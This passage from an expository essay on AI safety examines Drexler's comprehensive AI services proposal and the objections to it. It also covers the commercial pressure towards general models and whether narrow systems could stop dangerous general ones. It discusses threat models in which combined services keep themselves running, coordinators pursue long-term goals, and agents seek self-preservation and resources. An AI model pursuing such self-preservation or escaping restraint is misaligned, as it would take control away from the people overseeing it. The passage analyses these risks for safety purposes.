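Developers could also keep each system narrow and combine many of them. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) calls this approach comprehensive AI services. People would use a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task such as translating a document or designing a machine part. One service would develop new services, so the collection could eventually cover almost any task.

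Drexler expects this to grow out of the automation of research. If AI can speed up every kind of human task, it can also speed up the tasks in AI research. The technology would then improve faster and faster, although no single system would rewrite itself. The systems that develop services would be separate from the services, so people could test a finished service before using it.

Drexler's main example is translation. An excellent translator might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but its task ends when it returns the translated text. Because it can represent so many subjects, it lacks the safety that a chess engine gets from knowing only about chess. Drexler argues that strong optimisation helps to keep the translator on its task, because training it for both quality and efficiency should discourage it from using computation for anything else. This is plausible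 when the score covers everything that matters, but the score for Layzell's evolved radio did not.

One objection is that a well-connected collection of services is itself a general system. A service that only writes code can't keep itself running, and neither can one that only runs code on rented computers, but together they might. Testing each service separately would miss this, and 100 services can be combined in 10 billion possible sequences of five steps, too many to test one by one. Services that each work as intended could also do damage in combination, as trading programs did in 2010.

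Drexler agrees that the collection would be general, but denies that it would have to act like a single agent with its own goal. The businesses in a city can together supply almost anything without all working towards one outcome. He also argues that reasons to preserve oneself and gather resources come mainly from open-ended goals about the distant future, which a service with a short, bounded task doesn't need. But he accepts that organisations and some high-level AI agents may be drawn towards such aims, and he calls for more study of how to keep collections of services from behaving like agents.

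His reply is weaker when software, rather than a person, decides which service to use next, and his own proposal includes services that coordinate other services. A coordinator told to complete a two-year project has a long-term goal even if each service it uses finishes its task within a minute.

Another objection is that integrated agents may outcompete collections of services, for reasons like those Gwern gave for expecting agents to beat tools. Drexler has several replies:

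- **Value:** a collection that can develop new services already provides what a self-improving agent would offer, so companies have little reason to build the agent.
- **Difficulty:** an agent that safely rewrites itself is harder to build than a set of stable systems that improve the technology step by step.
- **Speed:** basic AI research could move fast with little human guidance. Products need more guidance, but customers benefit from it because it makes the products do what they want.
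- **Defence:** by the time anyone can build a dangerous agent, other people will already have very capable services, including security services that could restrain it.

Companies have since built general agents, which supports the objection, but the many narrow tools those agents use look a lot like a market in services. The main difference from Drexler's picture is that a single general model often coordinates the services. People then don't have to design the connections between them, but the proposal was meant to make that kind of agent unnecessary.

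### Commercial pressure towards generality

A company can spread the cost of training a general model over many products. Suppose a general model costs $100 million to train and $1 million to adapt to each job, while a purpose-built narrow model costs $10 million. Five jobs would cost $50 million with narrow models and $105 million with the general one. For 50 jobs, the narrow models would cost $500 million and the general model only $150 million. With these invented figures, the general model is cheaper from the twelfth job onwards. Its owner can also try it on a new job before paying to adapt it.

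The contest systems suggest that developers can also save effort by specialising a model that is already strong. Ficek and colleagues found that training their large model further for a short time gave better results than training their small one for much longer.

Running costs, however, favour specialists. The smaller specialist uses only about 3 billion of its weights at a time, yet it earned more points on single attempts than the unspecialised large model, which uses 55 billion. A company with one job to do millions of times a day therefore has good reason to buy a specialist. But if the cheapest specialist is a small general model with extra training, cost gives developers little reason to narrow what it knows. Aguirre's liability rules could change that.

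### Whether narrow systems would be enough

Even if narrow systems are safe and useful, someone may still build a dangerous general one. In 2022, Yudkowsky argued that no AI system weak enough to be safe could prevent this. He said that nobody had named anything such a system could do, beyond what people could already do without it, that would stop others from building a dangerous AI a year later. His usual example of a large enough action was destroying the world's graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. He did not recommend this, but thought that a system able to act on that scale would itself be dangerous.

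On this argument, weak systems can be safe, but dangerous systems will eventually appear even if careful developers build only weak ones. It is therefore an objection to the world claim.

Supporters of narrow AI can reply that governments could do the stopping instead of a machine. Governments could require licences for the most powerful systems, as Aguirre proposes, and agree with one another to enforce them. Narrow tools could help without being powerful enough to take over. The software that screens DNA orders is a small example.

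Yudkowsky's argument does not rule this out, but institutions have to last and cover nearly everyone who could build a dangerous system. The US reporting rules of October 2023 lasted only fifteen months. Better training methods would also let more companies build one. An agreement might still delay dangerous systems long enough to make them safer, which would be very valuable even if the agreement eventually failed.

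In his last reply, Drexler instead thinks that AI security services could restrain even a superhuman agent. These services would be limited in range but produce very strong results, so they would not be weak in Yudkowsky's sense. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a system that keeps to a bounded task can be strong enough to defend against a general agent. Proving Dovetail's hypothesis about domain-limited optimisers would help, but network defence is one of the hardest domains to limit.

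An agreement to build only narrow systems would also be easier to keep if people gave up little by signing it. They might give up little, because many of the things people hope to get from AI, such as new medicines and safer cars, involve well-defined problems with plenty of data, like the one AlphaFold 3 works on. Michaud and colleagues add that narrow systems may waste less computation on irrelevant knowledge and be easier to understand and verify.

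The main drawback of keeping systems narrow would be slower work, because people would have to do whatever the systems couldn't. Suppose narrow tools speed up 80% of the work in a drug project tenfold, and people do the other 20% at their usual pace. The project then takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, so it finishes about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast tools could not make it more than five times as fast. A general system that also chose experiments and dealt with hospitals might remove that limit, though clinical trials would still take as long as patients need to respond to treatment.
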